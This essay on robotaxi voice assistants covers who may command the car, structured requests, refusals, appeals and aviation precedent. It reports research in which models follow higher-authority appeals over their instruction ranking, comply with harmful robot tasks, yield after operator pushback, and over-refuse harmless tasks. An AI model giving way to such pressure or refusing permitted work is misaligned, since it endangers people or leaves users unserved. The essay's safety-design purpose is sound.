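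Spoken orders also carry assumptions. "Take the bus lane, it's Sunday" assumes that today is Sunday and that the restriction doesn't apply on Sundays. The car can check the first assumption against a calendar, but it needs to read a sign to check the second. If it accepts these assumptions without checking them, it repeats the mistake the Waymo made with the school bus in Austin.

Finally, anyone in earshot can give a spoken order, including a small child, a friend on speakerphone or a stranger at an open window. Fortune (2025) asked whether Tesla's assistant listens to everything said in the car once somebody has activated it. The question was about privacy, but it also bears on authority, because an assistant that picks up everyone's speech needs some way to identify who may give orders.

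### What the assistants in service can do

In July 2026, Waymo announced an assistant for its new Ojai robotaxis, based on Google's AI model Gemini. Passengers start it by pressing an icon on the screen, and can then ask it to change the cabin temperature or tell them about a monument they are passing. Waymo writes in *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) that passengers can ask the car by voice to pull over, but that Gemini has no other control over the car's movement or route and no access to real-time driving data.

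The assistant passes the pull-over request to the Waymo Driver, the company's name for its ADS (商傳媒, *谷歌 Gemini AI 進駐 Waymo 自駕車 化身智慧語音助理提升乘車體驗*, 2026). The ADS still decides when and where to stop (钟, *Waymo网约车Ojai搭载Gemini对话助手，三屏动态协同重塑乘车体验*, 2026), so asking Gemini has much the same effect as pressing the button. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes Gemini and the Waymo Driver as entirely independent, which is slightly too strong, because Gemini does pass on one kind of request.

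Before the launch, Wong had found the assistant's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a language model) in the code of Waymo's app. It ran to more than 1,200 lines. According to The Hans India's *Waymo Tests Google Gemini as a Conversational Co-Pilot for Robotaxis*, that version of the assistant could control temperature, lighting and music but not volume, windows or route changes. It also had to distinguish itself from the Waymo Driver, which is a sensible precaution because a passenger who thinks the assistant is driving may shout "brake!" at it and expect the car to brake.

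Tesla has expanded what its assistant, Grok, can do in stages. When Tesla put it in cars in July 2025, it could only talk. Release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.44.25.1* (2025) show that in December 2025 it began to add and edit navigation destinations, though only with its personality set to "Assistant". The summer 2026 update added phone calls, music and climate, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.27.200*, and Electrek also lists the glovebox. People can start Grok with a button or by saying "Hey Grok".

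Tesla's support page *Grok* still stated in April 2026 that the assistant issues no commands to the vehicle. Perhaps Tesla doesn't count a new destination as a command. But many owners use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes along the navigation route while a human driver watches the road, so a new destination changes the route the car follows.

| | Waymo's Gemini | Tesla's Grok |
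|---|---|---|
| How people start it | Press an icon | Press a button or say "Hey Grok" |
| Cabin | Temperature and other controls | Climate, music, calls, glovebox |
| Route | No | Adds and edits destinations |
| Driving | Can request a pull-over | No direct control |

Tesla plans to go further by letting Grok take orders for its driving system. Elon Musk estimated on 19 June that this would happen in about three months, in reply to a user who had suggested "turn right here" as an example (Vlad, 2026, *This is when Tesla's FSD gets voice controls through Grok*). In July, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the company was working on it, according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). On 20 September, three months after Musk's estimate, 星島日報's *特斯拉即將推出全自動駕駛系統重大更新* (2026) still described the feature as upcoming.

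In 2025 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto released a driver-assistance system that accepts spoken orders such as "go faster" and "pull over". A driver sits behind the wheel to correct its mistakes, but a robotaxi can't rely on having a driver.

### From a sentence to a request

Suppose a woman collapses in a restaurant and an ambulance takes her away. Her husband runs to the robotaxi he had booked to take them home, a friend gets in beside him, and he shouts, "Follow that ambulance, I'm her husband."

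The first step is to transcribe the speech. The recogniser should keep its second and third guesses as well as its best one, because one short word can reverse an order. If it can't tell "follow" from "don't follow", the assistant has to ask the speaker. The assistant can ignore uncertainty that wouldn't change the action, such as whether the speaker said "her husband" or "a husband".

Next, the system identifies the speaker and their role. Sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre, so microphones in different parts of the cabin pick up the same voice at measurably different times, and software can use the differences to identify the speaker's seat. The Ojai already adjusts each of its three screens based on which seats are occupied, so linking a voice to a seat would be a fairly small addition. Here the voice comes from the right rear seat, and the speaker's role is passenger.

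The system could also compare the voice with a stored recording of the account holder. But a man who has just watched his wife collapse may not sound like himself, and someone could play back a recording of him. A better approach is to write rules that rarely depend on voice recognition. Any passenger may stop the car, so nobody needs to prove who they are to do that. If only the person who booked may change the destination, they can confirm the change on their phone.

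A patient's husband has no more authority over a robotaxi than any other passenger, because "husband" is not a role in the authority table. His words are still useful, since they explain why he wants to follow the ambulance.

The third step is to classify the order. Taken literally, "follow that ambulance" is a tactical order, because it tells the car which vehicle to stay behind. It is perhaps an operational order too, since keeping up would mean matching the ambulance's speed. But he almost certainly wants to reach the hospital where his wife is going, which makes the order strategic. The assistant should record both readings, because a passenger is allowed to give the strategic order but not the tactical one.

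The assistant then has to work out which hospital the ambulance is going to, because "that ambulance" is no help once it has turned a corner. It needs to ask only one question: "I can't follow the ambulance, but I can take you to the hospital. Do you know which one?" If he doesn't, the assistant can offer the nearest emergency department and call a remote worker to help him find out. The nearest may well be wrong, since ambulance crews sometimes drive past one hospital to reach a better-equipped one. But he can change the destination on the way, and he will probably find it easier to wait for news in a moving car.

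The assistant doesn't need to check that he is her husband, or that she is in the ambulance, because any passenger may go to a hospital. It should check a claim only if the permission depends on it.

The fifth step is to look the order up in the authority table. Ordinary software should do this using the speaker's role and the type of order, without reading the sentence again. A passenger may change the destination but may not set the following distance or make the car exceed the speed limit or run a red light. California's Vehicle Code also bars ordinary vehicles from following within 300 feet (91 metres) of an ambulance on an emergency run, so even an owner could not order this.

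The system then sends the ADS a structured request, a short form with fixed fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Requested by | Passenger, right rear seat |
| Action | Change destination |
| Place | Emergency entrance of the hospital he named |
| Limits | All traffic rules apply; normal driving |
| Expires | 30 seconds after sending, unless the ADS has accepted it |

The form has no space for free text, so the ADS never receives the words "I'm her husband" and they can't affect how it drives. The ADS checks that it can reach the entrance within its operational design domain, plans a route and sends back an arrival time.

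Finally, the assistant should confirm the order by announcing what the ADS has accepted, rather than the language model's version of the request: "Going to the emergency entrance at St Mary's. Nine minutes." The screen should show the same words with a cancel button. If the order is to stop, however, the car should begin to act on it before confirming it.

Confirmation matters because small errors add up. Suppose, for illustration, that transcribing, identifying, classifying and resolving are each right 98% of the time, and that their errors are independent:

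chance that all four are right = 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

About eight orders in 100 would then go wrong. If passengers catch nine out of ten of these errors when they hear the order read back, fewer than one order in 100 would still be wrong. But frightened passengers may say yes even when the order is wrong, so they should be able to cancel at any point in the trip.

### Why the language model shouldn't decide

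A language model could in principle interpret the man's spoken request, decide whether he is entitled to what he wants, and drive the vehicle, but its decision can depend on how he phrases the request.

A language model receives the company's instructions, the passenger's words and any web page it has looked up as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part came from and train the model to give some parts priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) described how OpenAI did this with an older model, GPT-3.5. In some training examples, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked one, as when a company limits its assistant to cabin controls and a passenger asks it to speak Spanish. The model learns to follow both. In the others, the instructions conflict, as when the passenger asks it to ignore the company's limits, and the model learns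 to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

This training makes a model more likely to respect the ranking but doesn't guarantee it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3,538 examples in *IHEval*, and all of them did much worse when instructions conflicted. The best open-source model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with conflicts as simple as two incompatible formatting rules, and found that the models often failed to follow the rule from the higher-ranked source. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced them more than the official ranking did. This is worrying for a car, because a passenger may say "I'm a doctor, go through the light." Even if he is telling the truth, being a doctor doesn't give him the right to send a robotaxi through a red light.

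OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that further training raised the average score of GPT-5 Mini, a small model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of this ability. Larger and more recent models may do better. But Waymo provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to 钟. If one trip in 100 produced an order that the assistant should refuse, a model that was right 94% of the time would get about 300 wrong every week. Many of the test questions are deliberately difficult, so the real error rate could be much lower, but even 30 mistakes a week would be too many if they could send cars through red lights.

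The ranking also depends on the model correctly identifying where the words came from, and the model can misclassify text or speech from outside the car as an order from someone entitled to give one.

A separate authority table, rather than the model, determines the consequences of a mistake. If Gemini in an Ojai completely misunderstands a passenger, the worst it can do to the car's movement is request a pull-over that nobody wanted. The company can also test every kind of request on a short list in every kind of traffic, but it could never test every sentence a passenger might say.

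### Driving models that take orders directly

Some researchers are nevertheless building systems in which language directly affects driving. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested an early system, Talk2Drive, on a real car in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*. It turned remarks such as "I am really in a hurry now" into driving settings, while a human driver sat ready to take over. Remembering each person's preferences reduced takeovers by up to 65.2%. This shows that the system learned what people liked, but not whether it should have done what they asked.

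More recent systems use a single model that produces a path from camera images and words. These models tend to ignore the words because they can score well in training without them. In ordinary driving data, the images alone are usually enough to predict what the driver did next. For example, if the road bends left, the car went left.

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs the same simulated scene with several instructions, each with its own correct path, so the model can't work out the path from the image alone and has to use the instruction. The model can run in a mode that follows any instruction or in one that rejects unsafe ones. It successfully drove about 67% of the 220 short simulated routes in Bench2Drive, which was among the best results at the time but far from good enough for real roads.

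The two modes are useful for research in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. In a real car, though, the model receives the choice of mode as text in its prompt, alongside the passenger's instruction. It would be safer to set the mode outside the model, so that text in the prompt can't change it.

A 2026 paper, *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning*, used recordings of real driving instead. It gave an open-source driving model passenger-style instructions for 849 recorded scenes and measured the average distance between the model's predicted path and the human driver's actual path. Adding instructions cut this distance by 98.7%, but nearly all of the gain came from a few scenes in which the model without instructions had predicted absurd paths. With those scenes removed, well-phrased instructions cut the distance by at most 5.1%. The model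 also never controlled a car, so the experiment can't show what would have happened after its first mistake.

*ICR-Drive* (2026) tested how changes to an instruction affect two language-guided driving systems, LMDrive and BEVDriver. It ran each system repeatedly over identical simulated routes and changed only the instruction. Some versions were paraphrases, some were vague or contained errors, and some contradicted the intended route, occasionally while claiming authority. Even small changes in wording could make the driving substantially worse. This is a serious failing in a system that takes orders from the public, because passengers rarely word the same request identically.

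These experiments support keeping a fixed form between the passenger and the ADS. A paraphrased order can still confuse the assistant that fills in the form, but the error then appears as a wrong destination on a screen, where the passenger can correct it, rather than as a badly driven turn.

### What the separation costs

The separation makes the car less helpful than a good taxi driver. Gemini has no real-time driving data, so it can't identify the van when a passenger says "stop just past that van". It probably can't explain why the car is waiting at a green light either, and a nervous passenger may want that explanation more than a change to the air conditioning.

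The loss is greatest in the last few metres of a trip. IT之家 quotes a Tesla owner who thinks that telling the car which lane or driveway to enter would make it at least twice as useful in residential areas. For now, drivers can sometimes influence the route by switching on the turn signal early. He is only one enthusiast, but his point is reasonable, because passengers dropped at the wrong end of a street have to carry their shopping back.

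Much of this can be recovered without letting the language model drive. The ADS could send the assistant a description of what it detects and why it is waiting, as long as the assistant can send back only structured requests. The ADS could also offer a few stopping places that it has already classified as safe. The assistant would then only have to match "the second house on the right" to one of them, and a wrong match would at worst leave the passenger a short walk from the house.

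Driving style could work the same way. A woman in labour who asks for a smoother ride could get the gentlest of three settings, all of which obey the speed limit and leave enough room to brake. But the assistant couldn't grant a request the designers hadn't anticipated. If she wants the car to wait for her sister to bring a bag from the house, and the form has no field for that, the assistant has to pass her to a remote worker, who may be busy.

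## Refusing an order and saying why

A woman in labour is entitled to ask the car to wait for her sister, but the car can't do it if it wasn't designed to wait. Inability is one of the mildest reasons for refusing an order. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) sets out five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order, and all five apply to vehicles.

| Condition | What the robot has to settle | A vehicle order that fails |
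|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how | "Wait until my sister comes out", if the software has no such action |
| Capacity | Whether it is able to, now or ever | "Take me to the ski lodge", in a snowstorm outside the operational design domain |
| Priority and timing | Whether it can do it right now | "Turn round", while the car is letting a fire engine past |
| Social role | Whether the speaker's role obliges it | "Go to the beach instead", from a guest, if only the person who booked may change the destination |
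| Permissibility | Whether the action breaks a rule or principle | "Go through the red light" |

An order can fail the capacity condition in two ways, and a passenger needs to know which one applies. She can wait for the plough if snow has closed the road to the lodge, but she needs another taxi if the lodge is outside the company's service area.

The robot that Briggs and Scheutz built first checks whether it knows how to carry out an order, then whether the speaker's role entitles them to give it and whether the action is permissible. It detects some kinds of inability only when it tries to act. When it refuses, it gives the failed check as its reason. A car should check the speaker's role first. Otherwise, if a stranger at the window orders it to go wherever the last passenger went, it might answer "that road is closed" and reveal something about the last passenger, instead of answering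 "only the person who booked can choose a destination."

The robot's only principle for permissibility lets it refuse any order that could possibly harm anyone, including itself. This is too broad for a car, because any trip could possibly harm someone, so a car that applied the principle literally would refuse every trip. A car has to weigh how likely and how serious the harm is against the harm from disobeying.

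Briggs and Scheutz describe a demonstration in which a person told a small humanoid robot standing at an edge to walk forward. The robot replied that there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that it was unsafe. The person then said "I will catch you" and gave the order again, and the robot walked. Obeying is reasonable if the person is in position to catch the robot, but Briggs and Scheutz do not describe any check of this. A passenger who says "it's fine, there's nobody coming" gives a car the same kind of assurance.

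### Refusing, delaying and asking

A car should flatly refuse an order only when neither waiting nor anything the passenger could add would change the answer. Most orders it can't carry out as given call for a milder response.

A vehicle should delay an order that is unsafe now but will soon be safe. In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) describe a passenger who asks to move left while another car is approaching in that lane. Their software, which predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next two seconds, waits a second and a half and then changes lanes. If the delay will be longer, the vehicle should announce when it will carry out the order, or the passenger will think the order wasn't received.

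Offering an alternative makes sense when the purpose of an order is acceptable but the method is not. *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing in-car assistants, includes written rules of this kind. If a passenger asks to open a door while the car is moving, the assistant must refuse, give the reason and suggest stopping first.

Confirmation is useful when the car isn't sure what the passenger meant and a wrong guess would be worse than the delay of asking. The assistant in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) asks for it too often. It turns every request into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and then always asks the passenger to confirm. At 25 mph, the car travels another 45 metres during a four-second exchange about whether she really wants to stop.

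Passing the order to a person makes sense when they could supply a missing fact or permission. Google DeepMind's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the model controlling a robot asks for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

Software can do some of this sorting. Qu and colleagues use a model that estimates the probability that a spoken command explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The system refuses the command at 0.8 or above, holds it for clarification between 0.2 and 0.8, and carries on below 0.2, unless the remark has nothing to do with driving. In testing, it blocked all 23 unsafe commands and none of the 105 safe ones. It held for clarification a request to stay glued to the bumper of the car in front.

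These results are good, but the sample is small. Even if the 23 commands were a random sample of unsafe ones, a system that missed 12% of such commands would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. The system also reads only the words of a command at this stage. "Go! Go!" doesn't ask the car to hurt anyone, but it is dangerous if someone is standing in front of the car.

### Models that notice the danger and carry on

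Language models are fairly good at recognising danger in a written description. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that draws on US hospital injury reports. Three leading models of the time picked the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting whether an action would make the scene safer, with a best score of 74%.

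The models of late 2026 still have trouble with decisions. In *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the best-scoring reference model, Claude Opus 5.5, got only 56.1% of decisions about single moments completely right, and 61.5% of those about longer sequences.

Models can be much less likely to refuse a harmful order when they control a robot than when they answer in writing. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the type of control. Six of the models then controlled a real robot by directing its grippers, and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6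 Sol, which had refused every written request, did not refuse in any of its trials on the real robot.

The models often didn't recognise the object. But Claude Fable 5.1 read both the ammonia and the bleach labels in 21 trials, and in 18 of those it still tried to pour. A log entry showing that a car's software detected a pedestrian therefore doesn't prove that the detection affected the car's decision.

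*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested ordinary requests that are dangerous only because of something in the scene, which is closer to what a robotaxi would face. In one, a colleague asks the robot to put everything that needs chilling in the fridge, and one item is a Salmonella culture. Six models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when they only had to say what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of all unsafe cases, the model had flagged the hazard before going ahead.

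The whole increase came from three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The three closed models showed no measurable change. This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that two of the same closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, refused less once they controlled a robot. Alt's robot had ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour", while several of Sun and colleagues' setups made the model work out each movement, which may have made it less likely to consider whether to move at all. One study used only eleven tasks and the other five, so the choice of tasks could also explain the difference.

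The models that refused most reliably also refused too often. When they controlled the robot step by step, guided by either text reports or the simulator's camera images, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks undone, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. The simulated robot itself caused some of these failures. When the scene offered a safe way to do a dangerous task, both GPT models still declined or asked a question 84% of the time. A robotaxi that behaved like this would rarely hurt anyone, but it would often leave its passengers waiting.

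### What written rules change

Telling a model the rules doesn't ensure that it follows them. In one part of ASIMOV-2.0, the model receives written limits, such as a maximum of 20 kg that the robot can lift, and must then point to objects in a picture that the robot can handle safely. Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Longer reasoning before answering improved the results, as did further training on such limits.

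*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a medical robot, and on average they complied with 54.4%. The paper suggests that requiring replies in a fixed, machine-readable form, as robot controllers usually do, may itself make a model less likely to refuse. The scheme in the previous section may have the same weakness, because its assistant fills in a form for the ADS. The assistant can't be relied on to leave the form blank when an order is dangerous, so the form is worth having only because the authority table and the ADS check it afterwards.

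VehicleArena's written rules tell the assistant to refuse anything that compromises safety, which leaves a lot to the model's judgement. As a precaution, whatever the assistant does, ordinary software blocks opening a door or the boot while the car is moving and playing video while driving. These blocks cover much less than the written rules, but a passenger cannot get around them by persuading the assistant.

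Blocking an order can also make a car look safe without making it useful. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for models that drive from camera images and words, includes six requests that conflict with safety. It scores avoiding the forbidden action separately from completing a safe replacement, because a car that stops at every odd request would do well on the first and badly on the second. It contains no harmless versions of the six requests, so it can't measure unnecessary refusals.

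### Explaining a refusal

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of about 600 chatbot users, found that people viewed refusals less negatively when the chatbot explained them. How often it refused made no significant difference overall, though people with a strong need for clear answers disliked frequent refusals more. Passengers may well be less forgiving than chatbot users, because they can't leave a moving car as easily as a user can close a chat window.

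Some explanations help the listener decide what to do next more than others. *When Robots Say No* (2025) has people rate a robot whose supervisor orders it to carry an overloaded crate. One version of the robot replies that it is worried someone could get hurt. Another replies that it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly. The second kind of reply is better in a car, because a frightened passenger needs to know what will happen now more than she needs to hear that the car is worried.

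The same benchmark includes a robot that uses people's ratings to decide both whether to refuse an order and how to phrase the refusal. Ratings are a sensible guide to phrasing, but not to whether a vehicle should refuse, because a passenger's approval doesn't show that a junction is clear.

The explanation should give the actual reason for the refusal. A language model that composes a reason afterwards may produce a plausible one that had nothing to do with the decision. The software that refused the order should therefore supply the reason as a code, such as "person in path" or "role not permitted", and the language model should only put that code into words.

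A true explanation for refusing tells a dishonest passenger what to lie about. When a model in Alt's tests first declined a dangerous task, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times without adding information about the hazard. When the models controlled the robot step by step, using text reports or camera images, they then took the dangerous action in 22% of cases, about twice the rate in chat. Most of the models that gave way did so after the operator's first reply, a simple reassurance. In 220 of these step-by-step trials, Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original order twice and gave way after pushback another 54 times. The two GPT models never gave way in 1,131 trials with pushback.

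The car should still give its reason for refusing. A passenger who hears "I can't go on, there's someone in front of the car" may be able to point out that the "someone" is a poster on a bus shelter. The car should treat the passenger's claim as a reason to look again, or to get a human to look, and not as a fact.

### The passenger with chest pains

A man alone in a robotaxi feels a crushing pain in his chest. He orders the car to drive to the nearest hospital and run the red lights.

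The passenger has given two orders. He is entitled to change the destination, so the car should do that at once. The second order, to run red lights, is impermissible, and it would also save him less time than he thinks. If four of the eight lights on the way are red and each delays the car by 40 seconds, obeying them takes 160 seconds. The car would still have to slow down and check for crossing traffic at each one, for perhaps 10 seconds, so running them would save two minutes.

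There is a serious argument for deferring to a passenger who is having a heart attack and orders the car to run a red light. Two minutes can matter, and only he can feel the pain. Whoever wrote the rule about red lights wasn't thinking of him, and few people would blame a taxi driver who ran a red light at an empty junction at three in the morning with a dying man in the car. California's rules also allow an automated driving system to depart from the Vehicle Code when necessary for the safety of its occupants.

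A passenger with chest pains who orders a robotaxi to run red lights can judge his own pain well, but not the traffic on a cross street that he can't see. The people he would put at risk haven't agreed to it, and a robotaxi has no siren to warn them, as an ambulance does. If reporting chest pains got a car through red lights, people who were late for flights would soon claim to have them. Running the lights probably isn't "necessary" either when an ambulance can meet the car on the way, with a crew who can start treatment before he reaches the hospital.

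The car should set off for the emergency department, call 911 with its location and put a company worker on the line. It could say, "Going to St Mary's, seven minutes. I have to stop at red lights. I'm connecting you to 911 now." The dispatcher may want the car to pull over and wait for the ambulance, and the worker can arrange that even if the man has stopped answering.

The argument for obeying a passenger who orders the car through a red light in a medical emergency is strongest on a country road at night, when the nearest ambulance is forty minutes away and the car's sensors have a long view in both directions at the junction. The car can then check for the danger that the light guards against. Legislators could reasonably allow it to treat such a light as a stop sign when an emergency dispatcher agrees. Until they do, a company would need legal advice before relying on California's exception,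 and it should get that advice before such a passenger gets in.

### The passenger who wants to push through a crowd

A dozen people surround a robotaxi at night and bang on the windows. The passenger shouts "Drive! Just drive!"

A filter that checks only her words would probably allow this order, so the collision check has to block it, whatever she adds. Even at walking pace, a car can knock someone down and roll over them, and the Cruise crash showed how badly software can misjudge a person it can't detect.

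The case for making this refusal absolute is that it protects everyone, including pedestrians, who can rely on it even if they have never ridden in a robotaxi. No passenger can use the car as a weapon against protesters by claiming to be afraid, and the software never has to classify a crowd as a mob or a street party. Alt's results with pushback are a good reason to put the rule where no argument can change it.

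A rule that a robotaxi never forces its way past people doesn't protect the woman in the car, because attackers can learn the rule. It also removes an option she would have had at the wheel, since a human driver whose windows were being broken might be legally justified in forcing a way out.

That loss is real, but the rule has to cover every car in the fleet and every passenger who shouts "drive". Most people who surround a car aren't trying to kill anybody, and the software can't reliably identify those who are. The company owes her everything it can do short of hitting someone. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. That is fine in a warehouse, but a car that had only this rule would sit there for as long as the crowd stayed.

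As with any attempt to trap a passenger, the car should keep its doors locked from outside and leave by the first clear way out. It should call the police and connect her to a person. It should tell her this quietly, and only inside the cabin: "I won't drive into people. The doors are locked from outside, the police are on the line, and I'll leave as soon as there's a gap." Telling the people outside that the car won't move would only help the dangerous ones.

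A fixed refusal should therefore forbid one action while leaving the car able to take others. It also has to rest on factual judgments that someone can correct. If the car mistakes a row of mannequins for a crowd, the passenger should be able to get a human to check.

### Appealing to a human

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that when a machine objects to an order, a chain of command should let the user override the objection. On a public road, though, the passenger who gave the order shouldn't be able to override the vehicle's refusal. An appeal has to go to someone else who can see the scene and is accountable for the decision.

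Some refusals need no appeal, because the passenger can fix the problem more easily than a call centre can. If the car says it needs to know which of the restaurant's two entrances to use, the passenger can tell it. The refusals below do need an appeal, and the times are judgements based on what the passenger could lose while waiting.

| What the car refused | Time to reach a person | What that person may change |
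|---|---|---|
| Any order, when the passenger reports a medical emergency or an attack | 10 seconds, with the emergency call already under way | Destination, stopping place, way out |
| An order that rests on a disputed fact, such as whether a road is open | 30 seconds | The fact, if the car can check it or a second source agrees |
| An order from someone without the right role | 2 minutes | Permission, after contacting whoever holds it |
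| An order the car can't or doesn't know how to carry out | 2 minutes | Another way to do it, or another vehicle |
| An order to drive into a person | 10 seconds | Everything except that |

The car must already be doing something safe when it calls to appeal an order, because no appeal is quick enough if the car is still moving towards the problem. At 25 mph, it travels 335 metres in 30 seconds. If nobody answers in time, the refusal stands and the car continues with its safe alternative. The passenger can still end the ride, because stopping the car doesn't require anyone's approval.

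The person who hears the appeal can give in to pressure too. Alt suggests that an override should require the worker to explicitly acknowledge the specific hazard. The worker would have to say something like "I can see the mannequins on the left and I've checked that nobody is standing among them" rather than "Go ahead, it's fine." This would also leave a record of what the worker believed when the car moved.

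## Ranking conflicting orders and writing the specification

The simplest way to settle conflicting orders is to rank the people who give them. A company might put emergency officials first, then remote assistants, then passengers, and have the car obey whoever ranks highest. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist and stops, and an officer who has just arrived waves it out of the junction. A passenger who felt a bump under the floor shouts that someone is underneath, but the car moves because the officer outranks the passenger.

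Putting passengers first would fix that case, but then they could send the car through red lights. Putting the ADS first would let it overrule the police at a traffic break. Any fixed ranking fails somewhere, because the same party can judge one action well and another poorly, so the ranking has to depend on the action.

Gharib, Lollini and colleagues (2020), in *Governance & Autonomy*, apply this idea to a system that helps a driver overtake on a two-lane road. When the driver can see well, the system has no authority over them. In fog or on a sharp bend, where the driver depends on roadside sensors, it may monitor and warn. If it calculates that the driver can't overtake safely, it may also take control and prevent the manoeuvre. Driver and system can therefore change rank several times in one trip. The paper illustrates the model with an example but doesn't test it, and it assumes that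 the system judges gaps in traffic better than the driver does. Anyone who writes an authority table needs evidence for such assumptions.

### The pilot in command

Under American law, every aircraft has a pilot in command, who is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires, and must send the regulator a written report on request. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also gives an airline captain full authority over the rest of the crew, even in duties the captain isn't certified to perform.

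This "final" authority has limits. eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* requires a pilot to follow an air traffic controller's clearance unless the controller amends it, there is an emergency, or the onboard collision-avoidance system calls for a manoeuvre. A pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask immediately, and one who departs from it in an emergency or to avoid a collision must notify the controller as soon as possible.

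A robotaxi has no good candidate for pilot in command. An aircraft's pilot can see outside, has the controls and the training, and will be on board if it crashes. In a robotaxi, the passenger is on board but can't drive, the remote assistant is trained but sees only a delayed picture, and the ADS has the controls but can't be held accountable. The pilot's duties are easier to adopt than the role itself. Whoever departs from a rule in an emergency should depart only as far as necessary and report it afterwards. The ADS should query any unclear order and announce any order it isn't following.

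### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. At that height, it warns of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach, and at about 35 seconds it advises the crew to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

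One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic and moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the telephones and the visual conflict alert. The times below come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
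| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS advice, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, records that the Boeing's autopilot disengaged about two seconds after the advisory. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out twice that TCAS was advising them to climb. The first time, the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

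Each crew followed its own airline's procedures. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing operator's manual gave priority to TCAS. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but the combination led to a fatal collision. It might not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed only the controller. In the second case, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below.

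Investigators ranked TCAS above the controller because it intervenes only when other protection has failed, and by then there is no time to consult anyone. The German report, quoted by FlightGlobal, concluded that the only procedure after an advisory is to follow it, even against a controller's instructions. The United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) strengthened its rules accordingly, effective 27 November 2003.

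TCAS has priority for only about half a minute, and only over climbing or descending. The earlier traffic warning doesn't entitle a crew to manoeuvre. An ADS should have similar priority when it brakes to avoid hitting something, but not over a person's choice of route. Swerving needs more caution than braking because nothing coordinates it with the other driver, who may swerve the same way.

German investigators also recommended that controllers' screens show TCAS advisories. The Zurich controller never learned what TCAS had advised the Tupolev's crew to do. A remote assistant's screen should likewise show every order that currently applies to the car and who gave it.

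### Five rules and their exceptions

An order to stop should require less authority than an order to move, because a mistaken stop usually delays the trip by only a minute. But a car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing, or in the oncoming lane halfway through overtaking. In the example from Gharib and colleagues, a car that can't finish overtaking drops back behind the slower vehicle. "Stop" therefore has to mean "stop at the nearest acceptable place", as it does in the graded rule for passengers.

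A robotaxi that both a passenger and an officer have stopped should stay put until both stops have ended. Factories use a similar rule during repairs, when each worker puts a personal padlock on the machine's switch and the machine can't start until every padlock is off. But stopping a car shouldn't give someone the right to hold it indefinitely. The passenger may walk away without releasing the car, so somebody else must be able to end that stop after checking the cabin.

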